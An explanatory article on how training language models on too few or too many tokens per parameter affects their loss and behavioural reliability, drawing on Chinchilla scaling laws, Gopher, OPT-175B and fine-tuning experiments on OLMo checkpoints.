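# How under-training and over-training affect the behavioural reliability of language models

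## What counts as training a model too little or too much

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word (in English, a token averages about three-quarters of a word). At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, and a sampling step picks one. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size.

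Developers set those numbers in two stages. The first and longest is pre-training, in which the model predicts the next token in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, an optimisation algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the true next tokens more probable. D is the number of tokens the model processes in this stage. The second stage, post-training, includes everything developers later do to the weights to shape the model's behaviour. Examples are fine-tuning, which is the same sort of training on chosen examples such as well-answered questions, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

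Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, so lower is better. A loss of 1.95, roughly that of the models discussed below, means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

Adding parameters or training text lowers a model's loss, but both require more computation. For any compute budget, the compute-optimal split between the two is the one that gives the lowest loss. A model with fewer tokens per parameter (D/N) than this optimum is under-trained, and a model with more is over-trained. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) defines over-training this way. An over-trained model therefore has a higher loss than a compute-optimal model trained on the same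 budget. Developers usually know this and choose to over-train for other reasons.

### One budget, three models

The cost side is simple. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so running a model costs about 2N operations per token. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about 4N more. Pre-training on D tokens therefore takes about

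C = 6ND

operations. The rule comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, later checked it against a full count of operations for six model sizes, and the full count came to between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

The loss side takes experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. When they held computation fixed and varied only the size, the loss traced a valley: too small a model did badly, too large a model did badly, and the best lay in between. They also fitted a formula to all the runs, which people now call the Chinchilla formula after the model they built to test their conclusions:

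L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss due to the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. The middle term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the last term is the loss added by training on only D tokens. Both terms shrink slowly. Doubling the parameters cuts the middle term by about a fifth, and doubling the tokens cuts the last term by slightly less.

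Now take a budget of between 5 and 6 × 10²³ operations and spend it three ways.

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size term | Token term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 8 billion | 12 trillion | 1,500 | 0.175 | 0.089 | 1.95 |

The top row has the size and token count of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, and the middle row is Chinchilla. The bottom row is made up, though labs have since released many models like it. Across the three rows, tokens per parameter vary by a factor of more than a thousand, but the predicted loss varies by less than 3 per cent.

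The 280-billion-parameter model and the 8-billion-parameter model have nearly the same average loss, but for different reasons. Most of the larger model's reducible loss comes from too little training text, and most of the smaller model's comes from too few parameters. We can't tell from the average loss whether the two models behave alike.

(The 3 per cent does flatter the comparison. Above the floor of 1.69, Gopher's split leaves 0.30 and Chinchilla's 0.25, a cut of nearly a fifth in the part that training can affect, and it was enough to show in test scores.)

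How far can anyone trust these figures? The constants have already moved once. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered some 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

Two mistakes by Hoffmann and colleagues explained the difference. They averaged their errors instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop early, and they rounded the published exponents too much. The published constants imply an optimum near 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts both the paper's other two methods and the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The refit gives about 20. It also puts the three models above at 2.00, 1.97 and 2.02. The spread is much the same, but the small model drops from second place to last.

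The 20-to-1 rule has held up well since. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the original paper's parameter counts can be read in three ways, which differ by up to 15 per cent, and that all three give about 20 tokens per parameter. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) sets both exponents to one third, which also makes the best model size and token count grow in proportion as the compute budget rises.

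The form of the formula is less well supported. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), general-purpose regression methods predict held-out points from the Chinchilla data with almost half the formula's squared error. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) object that the formula adds a size term to a token term, which assumes that the value of extra text does not depend on model size. On a set of about 400 training runs, they found errors of several per cent where size and tokens were most out of balance. They propose raising the sum of the two terms to a power, k, fitted to the data. On their two main sets of runs, k was between 0.31 and 0.45, far from the value of 1 at which the new formula reduces to plain addition. On the original Chinchilla measurements, k was much closer to 1, and the new formula did no better than the old.

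An error of several per cent is as large as the whole spread in the table. So it is fair to say that the three models have "nearly the same loss", but the formula is too imprecise to show which of the two lopsided ones is better.

### From oversized models to over-trained ones

The first generation of very large models followed advice from Kaplan and colleagues, who had found that larger models learn more from each token. They concluded that additional compute should go mainly into model size, with the best parameter count N rising with compute C as C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens D only as C^0.27. Under that rule, a lab with ten times the compute would train a model more than five times larger on less than twice as much text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters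 and was trained on 270 billion tokens, or about half a token per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues found instead that doubling a model's size calls for doubling its training text. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computing as Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and used more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every test they ran.

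Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier study's different result to the learning rate, the size of the step by which training shifts the parameters. Developers normally lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run, set for about 130 billion tokens, so their shorter runs missed the benefit of the final small steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar account, tracing the error to measurements taken early in training.

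Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found that learning-rate decay explained little of the discrepancy. Across more than 900 runs, they first reproduced the older result, in which the best model size rises as roughly C^0.85, and then removed the suspected causes one at a time. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the computation in the model's final layer, which understated the total by about 10 per cent for the larger models and 90 per cent for the smallest. Counting it lowered the exponent to 0.70. They had also used a warm-up, the period in which the learning rate climbs from zero, that was too long for small models, and shortening it lowered the exponent to 0.60. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run lowered it only to 0.57. Tuning the batch size and other optimiser settings to each model size closed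 the remaining gap, giving an exponent of about 0.5 without any decay. The older result favoured giant models in good part because the small models had been trained under bad conditions.

Chinchilla's correction lasted as a piece of science but not for long as a recipe, because it counts only the cost of training. A popular model then has to answer its users, at 2N operations per token. The 8-billion-parameter model in the table spends 16 billion operations on each token it handles, and the 280-billion-parameter one spends 560 billion. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, put the two costs together. For a given quality they minimise

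6N × (training tokens) + 2N × (tokens served)

and the answer shifts towards smaller models as use grows. A developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model, and expects it to handle 2 trillion tokens over its lifetime, saves 17 per cent of all computation by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is 13.6 billion parameters on 2.84 times the data, and the saving is 28 per cent.

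Labs took the point. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a table of released models with their token counts, and a personal *synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026) carries similar figures up to February 2026. A selection:

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Pre-training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 2022 | 176 billion | 0.38 trillion | 2 | 2 |
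| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 | 286 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2025 | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 16 | 484 |
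| GLM-5 | 2026 | 744 billion | 28.5 trillion | 38 | about 710 |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that the ratio in the last column, tokens per parameter, had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022 among models with downloadable weights, and that recent ones stood at about 20 times the Chinchilla optimum. The smallest models in a family have the highest ratios, because a lab tends to train every size on the same data. Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens amounted to 1,125 per parameter for the 32-billion-parameter model and 60,000 for the smallest. No such table exists for the leading closed models, because their makers keep the sizes secret.

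The last two columns differ for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and route each token through only a few of them. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion, its active parameters, on any one token. It looks slightly under-trained if its training tokens are divided by total parameters, but dividing by active parameters gives 24 times the 20-to-1 ratio, which makes it look heavily over-trained. Neither answer is simply right, because the active count determines training compute, and so belongs in 6ND, while the total determines how much the model can store. The 20-to-1 rule also comes from dense models, which use every parameter on every token, so there is no good reason to expect it to hold for mixture-of-experts models with either count.

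*It's All Training* (2026) describes a small comparison in which a mixture-of-experts variant of a dense 600-million-parameter model reached the same final loss as the dense model on about a third of the tokens. The two designs evidently differ in how much they learn per token.

Whether a model counts as over-trained also depends on the data. The makers of that dense model trained it on 264 tokens per parameter, all synthetic text written for training, and call it over-trained "by web-data conventions". Besiroglu and colleagues mention a finding by researchers at DeepSeek that better data lowers the optimal ratio, and Videau and colleagues found that the optimum rises with the budget on one of their data sets and falls on the other. Their bands are adequate as working labels: 2 to 7 tokens per parameter for under-trained models, 10 to 40 for roughly optimal ones, and upwards of 56 for over-trained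 ones. The range near the optimum is broad enough that models trained on 15 and 30 tokens per parameter hardly differ.

### Other meanings, and overfitting

"Under-trained" can also describe a single vocabulary item, or token. Developers fix the vocabulary before pre-training begins, often using a different collection of text, so some tokens rarely appear in the training data. The parameters that represent such a token stay close to their random starting values, and a prompt containing it can make an otherwise sound model produce bizarre output. This can happen at any ratio of training tokens to parameters. The 600-million-parameter model just mentioned could have such tokens, because its makers built its 65,000-item vocabulary from one corpus, to keep many languages covered, and trained the model on another.

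Users who call a chatbot under-trained often mean that it had too little post-training. A model fresh from pre-training continues text, so it may follow a question with another question. Answering the question, keeping to the requested format and stopping at the end are behaviours that come largely from post-training. A model with 1,500 tokens per parameter can lack them, and a model with one token per parameter can have them, so a chatbot's poor behaviour is weak evidence about its D/N. A model that is too large for its data needs more text, one that had too few examples of a particular token needs more text containing that token, and one that behaves poorly for lack of post-training needs more or better post-training. From here on, "under-trained" on its own refers to D/N.

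"Over-trained" invites a different confusion, with "overfitted". An overfitted model has memorised peculiarities of its training examples, so that its loss on them keeps falling while its loss on new text rises. That requires seeing the same examples repeatedly. In the standard pre-training set-up the model meets nearly every passage once, so each batch is new text and the training loss doubles as a test. ("Nearly", because practice is looser: Chinchilla went through its Wikipedia portion 3.4 times, though that made up only 1 per cent of the mix.)

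Sardana and colleagues looked for a point at which extra tokens stop helping. They trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating data. Loss was still falling at the highest ratios tested, 10,000 for the smallest model and up to 1,000 for larger ones, and average scores on a broad set of tests were still rising. But the gains came more slowly than the formula predicts when fitted only to runs below 100 tokens per parameter, which is another reason to treat the 1.95 in the first table as optimistic.

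Kaplan and colleagues found that the penalty for overfitting depends on N^0.74/D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the size of the dataset. Overfitting is therefore a greater risk when a model has too little data for its size than when it is trained on more. Any harm from long pre-training is unlikely to be ordinary overfitting, which a held-out test set would catch.

### What reliable behaviour means

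Behavioural reliability is how consistently a model does what it should, whereas capability is what it can do at its best. Here, reliability means four things: the model follows instructions, stays on the subject, matches its confidence to its accuracy, and still does all three after someone modifies it.

Instruction-following is the easiest behaviour to measure. Testers write prompts with requirements that a program can check (fewer than a hundred words, no commas, a particular file format) and count how often the output complies. Rewording the prompts and running them several times shows whether a model complies consistently or only by chance. Requirements that call for judgement need a person or another model to grade the output, and both make errors.

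Only long outputs really test whether a model stays on the subject, because small departures add up. Testers count repeated phrases to catch a model stuck in a loop, and ask graders to mark where a text leaves its topic or contradicts itself. The important measure is how the failure rate changes with length, since a model that writes one page flawlessly can still produce a useless ten-page text.

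Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80 per cent of the answers to which it gives 80 per cent confidence. To calculate the expected calibration error, testers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The confidence may come from the model's token probabilities or from what it states in words, and the two can differ. Another common measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers and the truth (1 for the right answer, 0 for the others). It reflects both calibration and accuracy, so it can improve even if the model picks the right answer no more often.

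To measure the remaining trait, how well a model retains its training, testers score the model, change its weights, and score it again to see how far the score drops. The change may be fine-tuning on a new task, quantization (storing each weight with fewer bits, which rounds it) or adding random noise. A fair comparison between two models needs changes of the same size in both. This is hard to achieve because the same fine-tuning recipe can move one model's weights much further than another's.

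### Whether loss settles the matter

There is a simple argument that the balance between model size and the amount of training text does not affect behaviour. A model's behaviour is its predictions, and loss measures how good those predictions are, so two models with the same loss should behave alike, regardless of how they reached it.

Good evidence supports the argument for capabilities. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and tested a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model in mid-training) about every 43 billion tokens. The number of training tokens per parameter ranged from about 1, at the first checkpoint of the largest model, to 2,000, at the last checkpoint of the smallest. The tests were twelve sets of questions in English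 and Chinese, from trivia and reading comprehension to school mathematics. When scores were plotted against loss, all three models fell on the same curve. On the four hardest sets, every model scored at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then its scores began to climb. Another 28 models of 300 million to 6 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens, showed the same relationship between loss and score.

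Gadre and colleagues found a compatible result in over-trained models. Among models trained on the same data, average error over 17 tasks followed loss closely enough to forecast. Error on individual tasks was much harder to forecast, which matters to anyone who uses a model for a single task.

Du and colleagues claim no more than their design supports. They kept the text, vocabulary and architecture fixed and measured whether answers were right. They did not test whether a model followed a format, stayed coherent over ten pages, signalled when it was unsure or remained reliable after fine-tuning. They also explain why equal loss might not mean equal behaviour. Pre-training loss is an average over all documents, and performance on a question unlike anything in the training text may depend on other things, including model size. A large model trained on little text and a small model trained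 on a lot could have the same average loss but different weaknesses, with the large model failing on facts it rarely saw and the small one on facts it lacked the capacity to store.

Their data contain one faint hint of this. When they plotted published figures for Meta's LLaMA models, the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller ones at the same loss during the first tenth of its training, when it had seen at most about 2 tokens per parameter. They suspect that smoothing in the published curves produced the gap, but they could not test this without the checkpoints.

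The argument from loss is weakest for how well a model survives modification, because loss is measured at one setting of the weights. Fine-tuning and rounding change the weights, and two models with the same loss can differ in how steeply their loss rises as the weights change.

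## Gopher, Chinchilla and OPT-175B: large models trained on few tokens

If too little training text makes a model unreliable, the effect should be visible in the large models of 2020 to 2022, several of which were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter. These models are old, and most had little or no post-training, so they are a poor guide to how a modern chatbot behaves. But they include a rare pair, Gopher and Chinchilla, that were trained on similar data with the same compute, divided differently between parameters and training tokens.

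### How well the pair matches

DeepMind introduced Gopher in *Scaling Language Models* (2021). It trained Chinchilla on the same text collection, kept the same number of layers (80, each half as wide) and mostly reused Gopher's tests. The two models match more closely than any two from different labs, but Hoffmann and colleagues list several other changes. They sampled books a little more often and web pages a little less, replaced the optimiser with a newer one, altered the vocabulary slightly (94 per cent of the tokens stayed the same) and kept a more precise copy of the weights during training. The new optimiser alone gave a lower loss, so some of Chinchilla's lead doesn't come from the split between model size and training tokens. With only one run of each model, we also can't tell how much the results would vary by chance.

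A bigger problem is that Chinchilla reached a lower loss than Gopher with equal compute, so it should do better at anything that improves with prediction. That is a real effect of how compute is split between parameters and tokens, and it matters to a lab choosing that split. But it doesn't show that too few tokens per parameter harm behaviour in some way that the loss doesn't measure. Evidence for that would be a trait that changed differently from the others.

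| Measure | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, no examples in the prompt | 29.5% | 43.6% |
| TruthfulQA, ten examples | 43.7% | 66.7% |
| TriviaQA, no examples | 52.8% | 67.0% |
| Toxicity score, mean | 0.081 | 0.087 |
| Toxicity score, 95th percentile | 0.230 | 0.238 |
| Winogender, all pronouns | 71.4% | 78.3% |
| Winogender, male pronouns | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Winogender, female pronouns | 71.3% | 79.6% |
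| Winogender, neutral pronouns | 75.0% | 84.2% |

### Truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite a popular misconception as the answer. One example is what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. Chinchilla scored 14.1 points higher than Gopher when the prompt contained no example answers. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that better modelling of ordinary text can by itself make a model substantially more truthful, contrary to the findings in the original TruthfulQA paper.

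Two other figures suggest a narrower reading. Chinchilla's lead on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, was 14.2 points, almost exactly the same as its lead on TruthfulQA. A model that knows more will give fewer false answers even if it is no better at recognising what it doesn't know, and neither test scores a model's confidence. With ten worked examples in the prompt, Gopher scored 43.7 per cent on TruthfulQA, which equals Chinchilla's score with none. Ten examples teach a model hardly any facts and mostly show what sort of answer the tester wants, so a good part of the TruthfulQA score seems to depend on giving that sort of answer.

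Toxicity hardly moved. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 passages from Chinchilla without a prompt, and scored them with PerspectiveAPI, an automatic classifier of insults, threats and the like. Chinchilla's scores were a shade higher than Gopher's, and they judged the difference negligible. The Gopher team had already found that adding parameters made almost no difference to unprompted toxicity either. This makes sense for models without post-training: a model that imitates its training text more closely has no reason to produce less of the toxic part of it. (In their discussion Hoffmann and colleagues write that Chinchilla "seems less affected than Gopher" by bias and toxicity. Their own toxicity scores don't bear that out.)

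The gender results are harder to interpret. A Winogender sentence mentions one person by occupation and a second person, then uses a pronoun that the model must match to the right one. An unbiased model would do equally well whatever the pronoun's gender. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on male, female and neutral pronouns, but it improved by 3.2 points on male pronouns and 8.3 on female ones, so the gap between those two widened from 3.3 points to 8.4.

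In some of the sentences, the right answer contradicts the stereotype for the occupation. With male pronouns, both models scored 17.5 points lower on these than on the stereotypical sentences. With female pronouns, Gopher scored 9.1 points lower and Chinchilla 5.8. Each group has only 120 sentences, so this 3.3-point difference between the models amounts to four sentences. Chinchilla was better than Gopher at working out pronouns, but it relied on stereotypes about as much.

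Accuracy rose from Gopher to Chinchilla on tests with right answers, while toxicity did not change. Both results are consistent with a general improvement in prediction. Hoffmann and colleagues did not test whether either model followed instructions, got stuck in loops or stayed coherent over several pages. Meta reported more openly on instruction-following and loops in OPT-175B.

### OPT-175B's weaknesses

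Meta trained OPT-175B to be an openly documented equivalent of GPT-3. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022, *OPT*) copied GPT-3's size and most of its settings, offered the weights to researchers and published the training logbook. Their corpus held about 180 billion tokens, or about one per parameter. Their learning-rate schedule covered 300 billion tokens, so completing it would have meant training on 1.7 tokens per parameter, with many passages repeated. Both figures are less than a tenth of the compute-optimal ratio.

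On standard tests OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3, but Zhang and colleagues described its faults at some length:

- It handled direct instructions and blunt questions badly. Given an instruction, it tended to write a dialogue that began with the instruction, instead of carrying it out.
- It repeated itself and easily got stuck in a loop. Picking tokens at random according to their probabilities, instead of always taking the likeliest, made this rarer but did not stop it.
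- It made false statements.
- It readily produced toxic language, even after fairly harmless prompts.

They thought the technology "premature for commercial deployment".

Zhang and colleagues measured only the toxicity. The other faults are observations, with no rate given for loops or ignored instructions, and they say that other large models had the same limitations. They mention under-training in a separate passage that cites Hoffmann and colleagues, but only to say that more data might improve performance. They don't attribute any of the faults to it. They suggest instruction tuning for the trouble with instructions, a different training objective or a different way of choosing tokens for the loops, and a system that looks things up for the false statements.

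### Too little text or no instruction tuning?

The trouble with instructions comes mostly from a lack of post-training, not from under-training. A model without post-training continues an instruction instead of obeying it, and more pre-training on similar text would only improve the continuation. OpenAI's InstructGPT also suggests this. It was GPT-3, a model trained on only 1.7 tokens per parameter, with post-training meant to make it follow instructions.

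OPT itself later provided a more direct test. *OPT-IML* (2022) describes versions of the 30-billion and 175-billion-parameter OPT models after instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions. Both versions did significantly better than the originals on four collections of such tasks. Nobody had made the models smaller or repeated their pre-training with more text. If the shortage of tokens had been what stopped OPT-175B from following instructions, fine-tuning should not have helped so much. (The four collections consist largely of academic exercises reworded as instructions, so they are some way from the requests of ordinary users.)

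Some gaps remained after instruction tuning. Under similar settings, OPT-IML still did worse than instruction-tuned versions of Google's PaLM and T5 on two harder sets of questions, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. This comparison is weak evidence that under-training caused the remaining gap, because one of the better models was trained on fewer tokens per parameter than the optimum and the other on more. The largest PaLM had 540 billion parameters and saw 780 billion tokens, or 1.4 per parameter, which is about as few as OPT-175B. The largest T5 had 11 billion parameters and saw roughly a trillion tokens, or about 90 per parameter. Zhang and colleagues had already guessed that PaLM was stronger mainly because its data was better and more varied.

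Training data is also the most likely reason for OPT-175B's toxicity. Zhang and colleagues had the model continue each of 10,000 prompts 25 times and got more toxic text than from either GPT-3 or PaLM. All three models were trained on between one and two tokens per parameter, so the ratio can't account for the difference. OPT's corpus included a large amount of unmoderated Reddit discussion, which Zhang and colleagues suspect is the cause. Together with the similar toxicity of Gopher and Chinchilla, this suggests that the content of the training data affects a model's toxicity far more than the number of tokens per parameter.

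OPT-175B's repetitive loops are still unexplained. OPT-IML's headline results are task scores, and a model can score well on short answers but still repeat itself in long ones. Looping also depends partly on how the system picks each token, which has nothing to do with the tokens-per-parameter ratio. OPT-175B also had an unusually difficult training run. Its loss diverged repeatedly, and each time the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. They also changed other optimiser settings, and hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts. Any of these problems or changes could have caused a fault in the model.

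Some evidence also points against a general lack of coherence. Zhang and colleagues tested OPT-175B, without fine-tuning it for dialogue, on ConvAI2, a set of conversations in which each speaker has a persona. It scored 0.185 on word overlap with the human replies, against 0.183 for BlenderBot 1, which was fine-tuned for dialogue. They concluded that OPT-175B could maintain a consistent persona. But its replies were at most 32 tokens long, far too short to show whether the model loses coherence in longer text.

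The OPT family could in principle help settle the question of loops, because Meta trained its smaller models on the same corpus. The smallest has 125 million parameters, so 180 billion tokens is 1,440 per parameter. But the small models were also trained with far less compute, and a fair comparison has to hold compute fixed.

### Experiments that hold compute fixed

Since 2022, researchers have trained many families of models on fixed compute budgets and measured more than their average loss. The rule of 20 training tokens per parameter concerns only average loss, and the best ratio for a particular skill may be different.

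Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, looked for such differences. They trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. They measured each model's loss on the correct answers to factual knowledge questions and programming tasks, using the programming tasks as a stand-in for reasoning. For each budget, they fitted a curve to loss against model size and found the size at which the curve was lowest. They formed their hypothesis on one group of tests and checked it on another.

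On every test set, the best model for knowledge was larger than the best model for general text, while the best model for code was smaller and was trained on more tokens.

Roberts and colleagues checked whether this result only reflects the training mix, which was 58 per cent knowledge-rich documents and 20 per cent code. They repeated the experiment with other mixes, though only at the smallest compute budget, raising code from 11 to more than 80 per cent of the text and knowledge from 22 to 85. The best model size for a skill grew with that skill's share of the text. But at equal shares knowledge still needed a larger model than code, and its best size grew faster as its share rose. They hypothesise that facts are harder to compress, because a model can cover a lot of code by learning a few regularities but must store each fact separately.

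This is consistent with Chinchilla beating Gopher on trivia, even though Gopher had four times the parameters, because the effect is small compared with how oversized Gopher was. In the experiments of Roberts and colleagues, measuring the loss on a different kind of text moved the best parameter count by over 30 per cent at the smallest compute budget and by over 10 per cent at the three largest. Gopher was four to seven times larger than Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate of the optimum for its budget, so its extra room for facts could not make up for training on so few of them. The result is more worrying for today's small models, which are far smaller than the optimum for their budgets. If the pattern extends that far, their factual knowledge should suffer before their coding does.

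Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, measured accuracy instead of loss. They trained about 130 models of up to 17 billion parameters at five ratios, from about 10 to 160 tokens per parameter, and tested them on twelve sets of questions in general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They found that accuracy follows nearly the same formula as the loss:

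−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero, and the constants differ between tests. The formula has no floor term because a perfect model would answer every question correctly. For a fixed compute budget, the curve has a valley, as it does for the loss.

The researchers fitted the formula without the runs at 160 tokens per parameter or the runs that used the most compute, then predicted the scores of those runs with an average error of 1.8 percentage points. The formula cannot represent a score that falls as tokens are added, so a sharp decline at the highest ratio would have produced a large error. Over-training up to 160 tokens per parameter therefore does not seem to cause a sharp drop in scores on these tests, though many released models have ratios at least ten times higher.

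Gopher beat Chinchilla on four of the 57 MMLU subjects and four of 62 tasks from a collection called BIG-bench. Half of these eight were exercises in mathematics or logic. Chance is a better explanation than sheer size, at least for the MMLU subjects. Krajewski and colleagues checked how well the score on each subject predicts a model's overall MMLU score. For most subjects the fit (R², where 1 is perfect) was above 0.9, but it was 0.50 for formal logic, 0.53 for econometrics and 0.76 for college mathematics. Gopher won on all three, and because scores on these subjects track general ability so loosely, the weaker model will sometimes do better on them.

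None of these experiments tests the behaviour that matters to a user. Roberts and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer. Krajewski and colleagues tested models straight from pre-training, and they warn that instruction tuning and preference training could change the results. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) describes an even larger set of more than 1,300 models, with 50 million to 6.7 billion parameters, trained on fixed budgets, but it scores them on how well they predict web text.

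No published study up to 2026 appears to have tested whether an under-trained model follows instructions less reliably than a compute-optimal one trained with the same compute, so the claim that it does is a guess. A test would take models trained with equal compute but different splits between parameters and tokens, give each the same instruction tuning, and measure how often each follows instructions. This would need relatively little compute. The runs of Krajewski and colleagues include five that each used about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, from 3.2 billion parameters on 34 billion tokens to 0.8 billion parameters on 135 billion. Together, these five used less than 1 per cent of Gopher's training compute, and fine-tuning them would add little. The history of OPT suggests that any effect of under-training is small next to that of instruction tuning.

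## OLMo-1B: a model that did worse after fine-tuning when pre-trained longer

Over-training, unlike under-training, has been tested in a direct experiment. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of a model from different points in its pre-training and fine-tuned each copy on the same data. The copy with the most pre-training was the best before fine-tuning, but afterwards it was worse than a copy with about a quarter less pre-training. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining, meaning that beyond some number of tokens, more pre-training makes a model worse after a later modification.

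### Three models with public checkpoints

Most developers publish only the finished model, so outsiders can't fine-tune an earlier version. Springer and colleagues used three models whose developers had also released intermediate checkpoints, and chose six checkpoints of each.

| Model | Tokens at first checkpoint | Tokens at last checkpoint | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 0.04 trillion | 3.1 trillion | 35 to 2,600 |
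| OLMo-2-7B | 0.08 trillion | 3.9 trillion | 11 to 560 |
| LLM360-Amber-7B | 0.12 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 17 to 190 |

(OLMo-1B has nearer 1.2 billion parameters than 1 billion, which the ratios take into account.)

They fine-tuned every checkpoint in three ways:

- Anthropic-HH has 180,000 instructions, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. Developers normally use it to teach a model which of two replies people like better. Springer and colleagues used only the preferred replies, as examples to imitate.
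- TULU is a mixture of 490,000 instructions and answers, from which they drew 200,000 at random.
- LLaVA is a recipe for making a language model answer questions about pictures. It first trains an adapter between a vision model and the language model, then fine-tunes the whole to follow instructions about images.

The best learning rate, or step size, may differ between checkpoints, so for the two instruction sets Springer and colleagues tried seven rates on every checkpoint, from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁴. They kept the rate that gave the best score on the skill the fine-tuning was meant to teach, and averaged the results of three fine-tuning runs.

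For instruction tuning, that score came from AlpacaEval, in which a judge model (here the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct) picks the better of two models' answers to the same instruction. The usual reference model is GPT-4, but models this weak would lose to it almost every time, so Springer and colleagues replaced it with a model of the same architecture, fine-tuned on the same data at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. A score of 50 per cent means a model does as well as its reference model. Scores can't be compared across architectures or datasets because the reference model changes with them.

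They also ran general benchmarks that have little to do with the fine-tuning data. These include ARC (school science questions), PIQA (everyday physical common sense), HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a passage) and Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). A lower score on these after fine-tuning means the model has lost something it learned in pre-training.

### The fall after 2.3 trillion tokens

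Before fine-tuning, OLMo-1B kept improving on the general benchmarks through the last checkpoint. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the model pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 per cent lower on AlpacaEval and 2 per cent lower on ARC than the model pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. Scores on PIQA and HellaSwag fell similarly. Overall, the 3-trillion-token model dropped to the level of the one pre-trained on 1.5 trillion.

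Springer and colleagues also report a decline beyond about 2.5 trillion pre-training tokens when the model was fine-tuned on TULU. When it was fine-tuned on LLaVA, its average score on five tests of image understanding kept rising with more pre-training, but it lost more of its earlier abilities. On PIQA, this loss was larger than the gain from the extra pre-training. On ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande, the gap between its scores before and after fine-tuning grew.

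"Catastrophic" is a strong word for a drop of 2 or 3 per cent, and there is little evidence for where the decline begins. The last two OLMo-1B checkpoints are at 2.4 and 3.1 trillion tokens, so only one of the six lies beyond the supposed turning point. (The 2.3-trillion model in the text and the 2.4-trillion model in the list are the same checkpoint, at 2.353 trillion tokens.) That last checkpoint did worse than the one before it, but the results can't show whether scores would keep falling with longer pre-training.

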